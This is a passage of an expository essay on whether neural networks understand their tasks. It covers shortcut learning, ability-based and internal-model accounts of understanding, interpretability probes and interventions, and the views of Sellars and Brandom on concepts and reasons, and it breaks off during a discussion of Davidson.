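# Whether a neural network understands its task, and whether asking it can show what it has learned

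## What it means to ask whether a network understands its task

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such networks label photographs, read X-ray scans, play board games, predict the structure of proteins and hold conversations. Many do these tasks well, but the engineers who trained them often cannot say which rule a network applies, because nobody wrote the rule down and the network stores it only as a long list of numbers. This leads to two disputes, which people often confuse. The first is factual and concerns what a given network learned from its examples. The second is largely philosophical and concerns when, if ever, the network's skill should be called understanding.

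### How training works

A network consists of simple units, which researchers call neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input as numbers. In the example that Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses, a picture of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 numbers, and the network has to output whether the picture shows a cat. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so that a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs

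max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The next layer does the same with these outputs, and so on to the last layer, whose outputs are the network's answer. For a classifier, the answer is usually one probability per label.

The weights start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, so the first answers are worthless. To train a network to detect tumours, engineers give it hundreds of scans that they know contain tumours and hundreds that they know do not. A formula called the loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The algorithm repeats this step millions or billions of times, according to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Engineers don't specify which properties of the scans the network should respond to;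 those responses develop during training. In image networks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of activity that responds to one property of the input.

Good answers on the training examples prove very little, since a network can memorise them. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted them perfectly although there was no pattern to learn. Engineers therefore hold some examples back and test the trained network on those. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 1,281,167 training images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. Competitors must send their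 predictions for the test images to a server, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. Usually the split between training and test data is random, so the test images are new but of the same kind as the training images.

Most such networks give a single sort of answer, such as a label, a move in a game or a number. A language model is also a neural network, but its inputs and outputs are text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens. In its first and longest phase of training, it learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. They can also fine-tune it to do one narrow job as a specialised classifier would, such as sorting medical notes by diagnosis. But a language model can also produce a sentence about why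 it gave an answer, whether or not the sentence is true, while even a classifier with a thousand labels can only choose among those labels. The argument that networks that can't produce language are harder to check starts from this difference.

### The concept the designers meant and the concept the network learned

A held-out test can reveal that a network has only memorised its training examples, but not that it has learned a different rule from the one its designers intended. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training and held-out pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore gave the right answer for every picture: go by shape, count the white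 pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The held-out score couldn't show which of these the network had learned. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned to go by position.

Shape was the intended concept here, the rule that the designers meant the network to learn. Position was the learned concept, the rule that the network uses to produce its outputs. A learned concept is a shortcut if it gives right answers in training only because it happens to coincide there with the intended one. This shortcut was exposed by a distribution shift, a change from one kind of input to another. The designers intended shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it over position. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network,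 which applies the same detectors at every position in the picture, could not have learned this one.

Their medical example is more worrying. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common among some hospitals' patients than others', knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess. If competence means reliable success over a stated range of inputs, the classifier was fairly competent on scans from the hospitals in its training data.

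### What "its task" can refer to

Did that classifier understand its task? It depends on which of several things the phrase picks out.

A network's task can mean the score that training improves. In that sense the classifier was well adapted to its task, since recognising hospitals raised the score, but calling this understanding adds nothing to calling it a good fit. Some critics treat the score as a full description of what a network does. They argue that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The training objective does not fully describe the resulting system, and a model trained only to predict text may turn out to translate between languages. The same caution applies to optimists, because a high score does not guarantee that the network does what its designers hoped.

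"Its task" can also mean the rule that determines the right answers, such as what makes "pneumonia" the correct label for a scan. Anyone can state the rule for stars and moons, but nobody can state it precisely for most problems worth automating, which, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, is why people turn to machine learning. The network is then given labelled examples instead of the rule, and those examples will nearly always fit other rules too.

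Understanding a task could also include understanding its designers' purpose. A hospital wants a pneumonia detector so that ill people get treated, but neither the scans nor the labels include treatment. A network could therefore label every scan correctly without containing anything that corresponds to that purpose. Not everyone considers this a problem. Harvard Gazette reports that Idreos hopes for specialised models that identify cures for rare diseases, even if the models don't know what disease is.

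People who ask whether a network understands its task often also have in mind the domain that its data come from. Keyon Vafa, also at Harvard, and colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. Its routes were accurate 99 per cent of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its answers had invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonals through Manhattan's right-angled grid. The model had nearly mastered the task of giving directions between two points, but in Vafa's view it had no real conception of Manhattan itself. Freeborn similarly distinguishes whether language models understand human language from whether this gives them any understanding of the world that language describes. The two questions need different evidence.

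It is clearer to use "task" on its own only for the inputs, outputs and score that the training set-up fixes, and to say "rule", "purpose" or "domain" when one of those is meant.

### Which system, which target, and what counts as evidence

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) propose that any claim about machine understanding answers the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target, and that both need to be specified. "Language" is too vague a target, since it could mean the meanings of words, English syntax or something else.

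They distinguish four levels for S. A base system is a general technique or architecture, such as language models as a class. A trained system is one particular network after training, with its weights frozen. An embedded system is a trained system together with something it draws on while running, such as a web search or a person who prompts it step by step. A distributed system is the whole ensemble, so one asks whether the model and the person prompting it jointly understand logic problems, and neither has to understand them alone. Each level has a human parallel. One can ask whether human beings understand language, whether the graduates of a certain school understand English, whether those graduates understand formal logic when they have pencil and paper, and whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

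Distinguishing the levels is useful mainly for preventing overgeneralization. Evidence tends to come from one trained system, but people often use it to draw conclusions about neural networks in general. One small network sorted stars and moons by position, but this does not show that neural networks cannot learn shape, and a differently wired network could not have used position at all. Commercial products are harder to judge because a single product name may cover several models, with queries routed among them, and an outsider may not know which model produced the answer.

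Chen and colleagues distinguish what constitutes understanding from what merely indicates it. They imagine two scientists who agree on every fact about two programs that predict how far an object falls, but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark takes success on tests to be at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode takes it to be indirect evidence of the program's internal structure, which is what matters for understanding. If Dr Benchmark is right, a good enough result on a wide enough test leaves nothing further to find out, but if Dr Decode is right, the same result can overstate or understate what the program understands. Millière and Buckner list the usual reasons: test questions may have leaked into the training data, a superficial pattern may happen to track the right answers, or some side demand of the test may trip up a system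 that has the capacity in question.

More data will not settle the disagreement between these two scientists. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that differing assumptions about the criteria, more than disagreement about the facts, often drive the public debate over whether AI systems understand. It also notes that clarifying the concepts cannot by itself establish what any system does.

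### Class 949

Chen and colleagues give the example of a network trained on ImageNet that receives a photograph and outputs "class 949". They use it to show how a system's history might bear on what it understands, but the example also separates the question of fact from the question of philosophy fairly clearly. In ImageNet's list, 949 is "strawberry", between 948, "Granny Smith", and 950, "orange". The number comes from the order in which the curators sorted their category codes. In a different order, strawberries might have been class 12, and a network trained on that numbering would do just as well. The people who checked the photographs for the dataset had the word "strawberry", while the network had only pixels and a number.

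Investigators can test empirically which concept the network learned. They can show it strawberries on snow, strawberries dyed blue, or a pear with a strawberry's skin. The pear is a serious test because standard image networks depend heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which such networks classify as an elephant. The learned concept behind 949 might turn out to be something like "shiny red surface with pale specks", whatever the outline, or a pattern for which no human language has a word. If exhaustive tests and an examination of the network's internals all agree, the investigators know which concept it learned.

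People can accept the same findings and still disagree about whether the network understands strawberries. If understanding strawberries means being able to pick them out, then a network that does so reliably across a broad range of pictures understands them. Someone who thinks that understanding a thing means seeing how it connects with other things will object that strawberries grow, ripen, rot and get eaten, and that the investigators found no trace of any of this in the network. Others will doubt that "949" refers to strawberries for anyone except the people who drew up the list.

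The question of understanding can also be answered without finding out what a network has learned. A philosopher who holds that understanding requires conscious experience, and that networks have none, can conclude that no network understands its task without examining any of them. Even if this conclusion is correct, it doesn't help anyone predict whether the classifier will recognise an unripe strawberry.

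### Why anyone needs to know

In practice, people ask whether a network understands its task because they want to predict what it will do in conditions nobody tested. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a doctor with a puzzling case and an AI model that proposes an unexpected diagnosis. The model scored 95 per cent on a benchmark of medical diagnosis, but another model could reach the same score mostly through shortcuts, so the score does not settle whether she should believe the diagnosis. The model's record on similar real cases does not settle it either, because which cases are similar depends on what is causing the disease, which is what she consulted the model to find out. Queloz and Beckmann argue that only something that persists from case to case could justify trust in a new one, so she has to consider the process inside the model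 that produces its answers.

This part of the argument is hard to reject. Queloz and Beckmann also claim that any vocabulary fine enough to separate trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones brings back the concept of understanding under another name, which is more open to doubt. The doctor needs to know which concept the model has learned and the range of cases over which it holds. She could know both without using the word "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann would reply that philosophers who explain understanding as a grasp of causes, or as success that carries over to new cases, are describing what she needs. That reply works for those accounts, but it is much weaker against anyone who thinks understanding also requires experience, because the doctor doesn't need the model to experience anything.

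The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. People tend to overlook this gap because test results usually do predict how other people will perform in practice. A law student who does well in the bar exam has usually also acquired the wider knowledge and abilities that the exam samples, and examiners rely on that. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, scored within the top tenth on the same exam with no experience of legal practice and possibly without the ability to generalise that the exam is supposed to measure. Anyone who reads its score as a licensing board reads a student's is assuming a link between exam and practice that holds among law students but may not hold for the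 model.

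## Understanding as an ability and as an internal model

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, the two imaginary scientists who disagree about programs for falling objects, represent two families of theories. Dr Benchmark thinks understanding is an ability, while Dr Decode thinks it consists of having the right sort of internal model. Chen and colleagues designed the two programs so that these views would lead to different judgments about them.

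### Two programs for falling objects

Each program receives a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations: how far an object had fallen after 1 second, after 2 seconds and so on. It finds the right row and returns the distance. EQUATION stores no observations and computes the distance from Newton's physics as

d = ½gt²,

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one particular test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION 76 per cent. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, whereas LOOK-UP's figures come from real falls.

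Air resistance hardly affects a stone over a short drop. For 2 seconds, EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres, and LOOK-UP has practically the same figure in its table. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION computes 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has no row for that time and gives no answer. A test that used only times from the table would not reveal this difference.

A programmer could patch LOOK-UP by having it draw a straight line between neighbouring rows. The table gives 19.6 metres at 2 seconds and 44.1 metres at 3 seconds, so the patched program would give 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, which is about 1.2 metres too far. With a row for every tenth of a second, the error would be at most about 1.2 centimetres. The patched program would then pass nearly any test within the table's range without containing a law of falling. Neural networks often resemble this patched program more than they resemble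 either original program.

### The ability account

Someone who understands falling objects can predict how far a stone will drop, spot a measurement that must be wrong, and work out what would change if the stone fell for twice as long. On the ability account, understanding is the ability to do such things reliably and flexibly, including in unfamiliar cases. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about which abilities matter most. Chen and colleagues list prediction, problem solving, judging between rival explanations, and answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

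The view draws on several ideas from twentieth-century philosophy. Ludwig Wittgenstein identified the meaning of a word with its use. Later writers extended this to understanding, saying that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. Wittgenstein denied that this requires any particular representation in the head. Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, which Freeborn describes as the difference between having a catalogue of propositions and having a trained disposition to act appropriately. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether an observer could tell their side of a typed conversation from a person's. According to MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), he wanted a definition of intelligence that applied to both people and machines.

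That ambition is also the best reason for ignoring a system's internal workings. Teachers credit pupils with understanding long division without examining their brains, and two pupils may do the same sum in different ways. If the difference never affected what either could do, it would be odd to say that only one understood division. A definition that required human-like internal workings would also exclude machines before anyone had tested them.

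The ability account does not automatically favour the program with the higher score. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers treat a benchmark score as evidence of a more general ability and rarely care about the benchmark's finite set of questions. A defender of the ability account can therefore prefer EQUATION, because it can handle 2.5 seconds and LOOK-UP can't.

It is harder to say exactly which ability EQUATION has. It is accurate for compact objects in a vacuum but would be badly wrong for a feather in a living room, so "understands falling objects" may claim too much. It would also be wrong on the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 metres per second squared and a stone falls only 3.2 metres in 2 seconds. A person who knows the formula can work this out by changing g, but EQUATION receives only a time, so it will still output 19.6 metres unless somebody changes g for it. If abilities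 are all that count, EQUATION has no understanding of falling on the Moon, even though changing one number in its formula would give the right answer. Dr Decode would regard that as a reason to look at the formula.

### Block's table

The best-known argument against the ability account uses a table much larger than LOOK-UP. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance even though only one of them was intelligent.

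Block's example is a machine built to pass Turing's test. Only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour. Suppose people went through all of them and stored those in which the machine's side always made sense. Whenever the judge typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with exactly the exchange so far and print its next line. It would converse like an ordinary person for an hour. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, and that what goes on inside a system therefore matters to whether it is intelligent.

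Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. A defender of abilities could object that the machine has nothing to say once its one-hour table runs out. Its builders could extend the table to two hours or a lifetime, and Block could then ask whether a lifetime of good conversation would be enough. This dispute about what is possible in principle has no obvious end.

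The practical reply, that nobody could build the table, is much stronger. Even if only ten words made sense at each point in a conversation, a conversation of 100 words could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The same holds for many other tasks. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, so a network that classifies new pictures well cannot be retrieving stored answers to all of them. Good performance on new cases therefore rules out Block's table as an explanation of how any real system manages such tasks.

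This reply has two limits that matter for specialised networks. First, some narrow tasks have so few possible inputs that a network could store every answer in a table. Whole numbers from 0 to 112 form only 12,769 ordered pairs, so a network trained to add them could memorise every sum, and networks trained on a version of this task do begin by memorising. Second, a network that doesn't use a table may still use a shortcut, such as sorting stars from moons by position, which works for new pictures like those used in training. To show that a network has the ability its designers wanted, testers need new cases in which the intended concept and the likely alternatives give different answers.

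### The internal-model account

Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because, unlike LOOK-UP, it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. A longer table would score better but still lack this representation. Accounts of this kind locate understanding in a system's internal model, a structure that mirrors how the parts of a domain depend on one another and that the system uses to produce its outputs.

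Freeborn has worked out a version for neural networks, which he calls systematic understanding. The notion is deliberately minimal. It could apply to people, machines or organisations, and he doesn't claim that it captures everything "understanding" means in everyday use. It has three conditions.

The system must contain an adequate internal model of some property of its target. The model can be inaccurate in places as long as it suits the purpose, so ignoring air resistance does not disqualify EQUATION.

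Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, must connect the model to the target. In EQUATION, t must stand for seconds since release and d for metres fallen. For an image network, the links include the camera that turns light into pixel values and the list that turns output 949 into "strawberry". Freeborn requires these links to be fixed before use and to operate automatically. Otherwise, an onlooker could find understanding in almost anything by choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards. The system that understands is therefore often the whole pipeline, from camera to label, and not the trained network alone.

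The system must also be able to derive reliable predictions from the model, and it must not get them by luck or by memorising the data. To separate a model from a memory Freeborn uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of a real pattern. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full list and that supports predictions clearly better than chance. Written as a formula, a hypothesis H compresses the data D if

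L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of whatever must be added to recover the data from it, and L(D) is the length of the plain list.

Falling objects can illustrate this with some invented numbers. Suppose the times are given, listing each measured distance takes 12 bits, and writing down the formula with its value of g takes 200 bits. Each measurement also needs a 4-bit correction to the formula's result because of air resistance and stopwatch errors. For 1,000 measurements, the list takes 12,000 bits, while the formula and corrections take 200 + 4,000 = 4,200. For 10 measurements, the list is shorter, at 120 bits compared with 240 for the formula and corrections. Each new measurement lengthens the list but not the formula. Memorisation amounts to storing the whole list, so it is the extreme case in which a system achieves no compression.

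Compression is not enough for understanding, because a shortcut compresses too. "Top right or bottom left means star" is much shorter than a list of every picture and its label. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness. Investigators change only features that should not affect the right answer, such as the background of a photograph. A system that tracks the property should still give approximately the same prediction. The position rule fails when a star moves to the top left or bottom right.

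Freeborn accepts that the choice of which features should not matter depends on the investigators' interests, so the test depends partly on the concept the designers intended. If they had wanted a position detector, moving the star should have changed the output, and the same network would have passed. A network's systematic understanding is therefore understanding of a particular property, and it can understand position perfectly well without understanding anything about shape.

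### Concepts, states of the world and principles

An internal model might be anything from a single useful distinction to a whole physical theory. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide this range into three tiers. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things connect, and ask what researchers have found inside language models that could make those connections.

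The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which a model has when one feature links the many ways the same thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge under different descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. The feature's activity peaked only for that bridge, which suggested that it represented the Golden Gate Bridge specifically rather than bridges or famous landmarks in general.

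In the next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features to represent facts. It might link the feature for the bridge to one for San Francisco, so that activating the first activates the second. Some facts change while a model is running. For example, a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello keeps an updated record of which pieces are on which squares.

A model reaches principled understanding, the highest tier, when it stops relying on memorised cases and finds a compact procedure that generates them. This happened in a network trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallised understanding, in which training has fixed such a procedure in the network's weights, from fluid understanding, in which a system works out a new principle while dealing with an unfamiliar problem. A network can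 have crystallised understanding without fluid understanding.

In terms of these tiers, LOOK-UP stores facts about falls but lacks a principle that connects them. EQUATION has a principle, but its only input is a number of seconds, so it doesn't need to recognise a fall under different descriptions. If each tier builds on the one below, as Beckmann and Queloz intend, then EQUATION has the top tier without the bottom one. This suggests that for a narrow network the tiers work better as separate questions than as a hierarchy. It doesn't refute the scheme, which Beckmann and Queloz devised for systems with far more varied inputs.

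### When something inside counts as a representation

An internal model doesn't help a system that never uses it. If a programmer added EQUATION's formula to LOOK-UP's code but never connected it to the output, an investigator who searched the code would find Newtonian physics, but the program would still have no answer for 2.5 seconds. Chen and colleagues argue that if someone constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say that they understood it, even if neuroscientists found information corresponding to the law in their brain.

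Investigators often look for an internal model in a neural network with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read information from the network's internal activity. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who replies that a probe's success is to be expected. Any system that learns to predict data from a complicated process will have internal activity that correlates with the variables of that process, since efficient compression requires it. This correlation is not enough to make the activity a representation of those variables. For example, a suitable classifier could locate the jet stream in the numbers of a climate simulation that has no variable for it, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams.

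One reply, which Beckmann and Queloz take from recent work by Yetman and by Williams, is that a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour towards that thing and helps to explain why the model succeeds. Researchers can test for a causal role with an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal activity. When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet steered conversations towards the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. Freeborn likewise distinguishes probes, which show that information is present, from interventions, which can show that the output depends on it.

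That experiment is better evidence that the feature has a causal role than that the model's normal success depends on it, which is the second half of the condition. The experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum, a level that never occurs in ordinary use, so the result shows what the feature can do to the output. To test whether normal success depends on the feature, one would also want to switch it off and see whether the model lost its competence about that bridge in particular.

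A causal role alone might not exclude the jet stream either, because shifting the jet stream in a simulation would also change the simulated weather. This is a good reason to also require that the internal state have the function of representing something. Beckmann and Queloz draw on Mollo and Millière, who argue that a network's states can acquire such functions because training is a kind of selection. The algorithm strengthens whatever helps to produce right answers, and a state that it kept because it tracked the bridge has the function of tracking the bridge. Its activation by anything else then counts as a mistake. This matters because a concept, unlike a mere correlation, can be misapplied. A simulation that programmers wrote from physical equations has no comparable history of selection for a jet-stream detector.

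The two requirements together answer the sceptic reasonably well, but they leave open which concept a network has learned. The pneumonia classifier responded to a metal token because doing so improved its score. The function of that response could have been to detect the token, the hospital or the disease. If it was to detect the token, the classifier was right every time it saw one, but if it was to detect pneumonia, the classifier was wrong about every healthy patient from that hospital whom it labelled as ill. The training history fits all three descriptions because the token, the hospital and the disease tended to occur together in the training scans. Investigators can say more about what the response tracks by testing the classifier on scans in which the three do not all occur together, a test that a defender of the ability account would already recommend.

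### Mixed accounts and degrees of understanding

Each side has borrowed from the other. Defenders of the ability account who require success in new cases have to specify which changes to a case should not change the answer, and that is a claim about the structure of the domain. If defenders of the internal-model account require that the network use its model to produce its answers, they have made behaviour part of the definition. Chen and colleagues ask whether the two kinds of account might converge in practice even though they differ in principle. Some philosophers combine them openly. Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding as compression, for example, includes both representations and the capacities they support. Freeborn's account is also a mixture, since its third condition is an ability.

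They still disagree about the patched table. Over the range of times it covers, the table predicts falls about as well as EQUATION, and perhaps better in ordinary air. Someone who cares only about performance in that range has no reason to rank it below EQUATION, but someone who cares about internal models clearly does, because the table contains thousands of separate entries where one relation would do.

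Both sides can agree that understanding comes in degrees, but they measure it differently. On the ability account, deeper understanding means performing better or over a wider range. On the internal-model account, it can mean grasping principles that are more basic. Freeborn illustrates this with three astronomers, each of whom understood more than the one before. Tycho Brahe could predict the planets' positions a short time ahead by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force.

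Freeborn then trained two versions of a network on a subset of Brahe's observations of Mars. The baseline version learned the planet's longitude and latitude directly as curves over time. It reproduced the recorded positions, interpolated between them and captured real regularities, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards across the sky, but it contained nothing about ellipses. The other version had Kepler's geometry built in and had to learn only the particular orbit. It arrived at an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle) of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687 days.

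The second version looks much more like a system that understands orbits, but Freeborn admits that one can ask how much of this apparent understanding comes from the network and how much from the structure he built around it. The comparison shows that how designers connect a network to its target can determine what sort of model it can form, but it does not show that a network would discover ellipses by itself.

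### Fractured understanding

The baseline network is an example of what Freeborn expects from deep learning (training networks with many layers) in general. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that such networks often acquire real understanding, but that it usually consists of many locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A neuron that passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero computes a function made of two straight parts. A network of such neurons computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at their edges. If trained on falling objects, the network would approximate Newton's curve with a chain of straight segments, much like the patched table.

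In a simple case, a network's segments join the correct distances at each whole second up to 5 seconds. The network is accurate at those points and never more than about 1.2 metres out in between. It has no more corners past 5 seconds, so it continues its last segment, which rises by 44.1 metres per second. For a fall of 10 seconds it would output 122.5 + 5 × 44.1 = 343 metres, while the formula gives 490.

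Freeborn does not think that straight pieces rule out understanding. What matters is whether the pieces are organised in a way that preserves the structure of the target, and sometimes they are. He describes five ways in which they typically fall short:

- The variables that a network uses internally may match neither the natural variables of the domain nor any human concept.
- The network may have many local rules where a few principles would cover everything.
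- A small and irrelevant change to the input may carry it across an edge between pieces, after which the network behaves quite differently.
- The network may rely on regularities that hold only in the training data.
- The factors that matter may be spread over many neurons and mixed together, so that the network cannot easily reuse one of them separately.

He also explains that patchworks should be common because large networks are flexible enough to contain them, and because training works by small local improvements and so tends to find a patchwork before anything more unified. Once the patchwork gives good answers, the loss is low, and further training does little to reorganise the network. Some training methods do encourage reorganisation, for example by penalising large weights, and the clock-arithmetic network needed such a penalty to find its general procedure.

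The hypothesis explains how a system can do very difficult things and then fail at something easy, which both enthusiasts and sceptics struggle to account for. Beckmann and Queloz reach a compatible view of language models. They argue that sophisticated mechanisms and crude rules of thumb work side by side within a single model, so the right question is which is handling a given task.

The evidence that fracturing is the normal case is weaker. Freeborn examines four small systems in detail, mainly as examples of successful understanding. He bases his claim that patchworks are typical on general arguments about training and on other people's findings, such as Geirhos and colleagues' work on shortcuts and a study of arithmetic in language models that found a collection of heuristics instead of one rule for addition. He also allows that some networks become unified and that much human understanding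 is piecemeal, as when a physicist catches a ball without solving any equations. Because he allows these exceptions, no single network could refute the hypothesis. Its more specific predictions are easier to test. Competence should drop abruptly at particular boundaries, and networks should become more unified when training rewards simplicity and the domain has a simple rule.

### What follows for a network with one task

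On the ability account, a network trained only to recognise strawberries in photographs understands its task for whatever range of pictures it handles reliably. If it fails with unripe strawberries, its ability is narrower than its designers may have hoped. Its lack of knowledge about jam is not an objection unless someone claims that it understands jam.

On the internal-model account, investigators would also have to find out whether the network contains a feature that unites the different appearances of strawberries, whether its answers depend on that feature, and whether the feature survives changes that shouldn't matter. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the network might have a concept and very little else. If its good results came from hundreds of unrelated local rules, Dr Benchmark could say that it fully understood the task, while Dr Decode could say that its understanding was fractured.

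Neither account requires the network to use language. Freeborn's examples include a child who can tell dogs from cats without being able to explain how, and he explicitly does not require language for the links between a model and its target. But he regards understanding in explicit symbols as part of a scientific ideal, because other people can inspect, criticise and improve what someone has written down. A network that does not express what it has learned in symbols falls short of this ideal, but it may still understand its task as well as the child understands the difference between dogs and cats.

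## Understanding as the ability to give reasons

The ability account and the internal-model account can both accept that a child who tells dogs from cats without being able to explain how understands the difference. Some philosophers hold that the child, however reliably she sorts them, doesn't have the concept of a dog until she can also give reasons for saying "that's a dog" and use it as a reason for further claims. On this view, language is part of understanding as well as a way of checking it. A network that cannot use language would therefore lack understanding, even if investigators could find out everything it had learned by other means.

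### The parrot that says "That's red"

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars came to this view by asking, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), what makes a simple observation an expression of knowledge. For example, someone might look at a lawn and say "This is green". One answer is that the remark expresses knowledge because the speaker tends to make it when, and only when, looking at something green in standard conditions. Philosophers call this the thermometer view, since a thermometer is right about the temperature in much the same way.

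Sellars accepted half of this answer. He agreed that a reliable tendency gives the remark authority, because a listener can infer from the remark that something green is there. But he thought that the speaker must also recognise this authority, which means knowing that such remarks are reliable signs of green things and which conditions count as standard. A thermometer's readings have authority too, but the thermometer does not recognise it. Sellars wrote that describing a state as knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

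This seems to make learning impossible, because nobody could know that their reports were reliable without first making some observations. Sellars replied that the early reports need not have been knowledge when the speaker made them. A child may say "This is green" out of habit for years. Later the same person remembers those occasions and can cite them as evidence that the reports are reliable. So something that merely responds can come to have knowledge, if it eventually becomes able to look back and give reasons.

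Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, develops this into a theory of concepts. He compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" and with a thermostat that switches on the heating when the temperature drops. Parrot and thermostat both sort their surroundings into kinds, but so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some environments and not in others. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured". The argument has two premises:

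1. To have a concept is to know in practice what follows from applying it, what it follows from and what it rules out.
2. A system that only gives a fixed response to one kind of stimulus knows none of this.

Such a system therefore has no concept of that kind of thing, however reliable its responses. It also follows that nothing can have just one concept, since the first premise defines each concept by its links to others.

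The strawberry classifier fails the condition in the first premise. It can output 949, but it cannot conclude that the thing in the photograph is a fruit or once grew on a plant. Its probabilities also don't track which things exclude each other. They usually add up to one, so the probability of "strawberry" can rise only if that of another label falls, which looks a little like treating "strawberry" as incompatible with "orange". But the same trade-off would apply to a photograph of a bowl containing both fruits.

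It is less clear whether the condition requires words. Brandom (2018) holds that this sort of content is expressed mainly in declarative sentences, because a sentence can both serve as a reason and need one. But he also describes the mastery of inferences as practical know-how that does not depend on formal logic. Someone who sees lightning and expects thunder is relying on what lightning and thunder are. A similar step occurs inside a network, without a sentence being produced, in the link that Beckmann and Queloz describe, where a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activates one for San Francisco.

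Sellars listed, as one possible view of non-logical inferences, that they are mere associations, "concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'". He rejected that view of human thought, but it is harder to reject for a trained network. A person can come to see that they made a bad inference. During training, a network is corrected by a loss function and an algorithm that engineers supply. Once the weights are frozen, nothing in an ordinary classifier responds to its mistakes as mistakes.

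Gauker (2026) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves between thoughts are or provides any basis for evaluating them. He proposes that basic communication in language can rest on thinking in images. If so, speakers already rely on thinking that isn't modelled on speech, and Sellars gave too little support for the inference that a being without sentences has no thoughts.

### Davidson on belief and error

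Davidson tried to provide that support with an argument about belief. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog believes the cat went up that oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He can make little sense of the question. He argues that the dog would need many other beliefs to believe something about a tree, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn, and nobody knows how to tell whether a dog has them.

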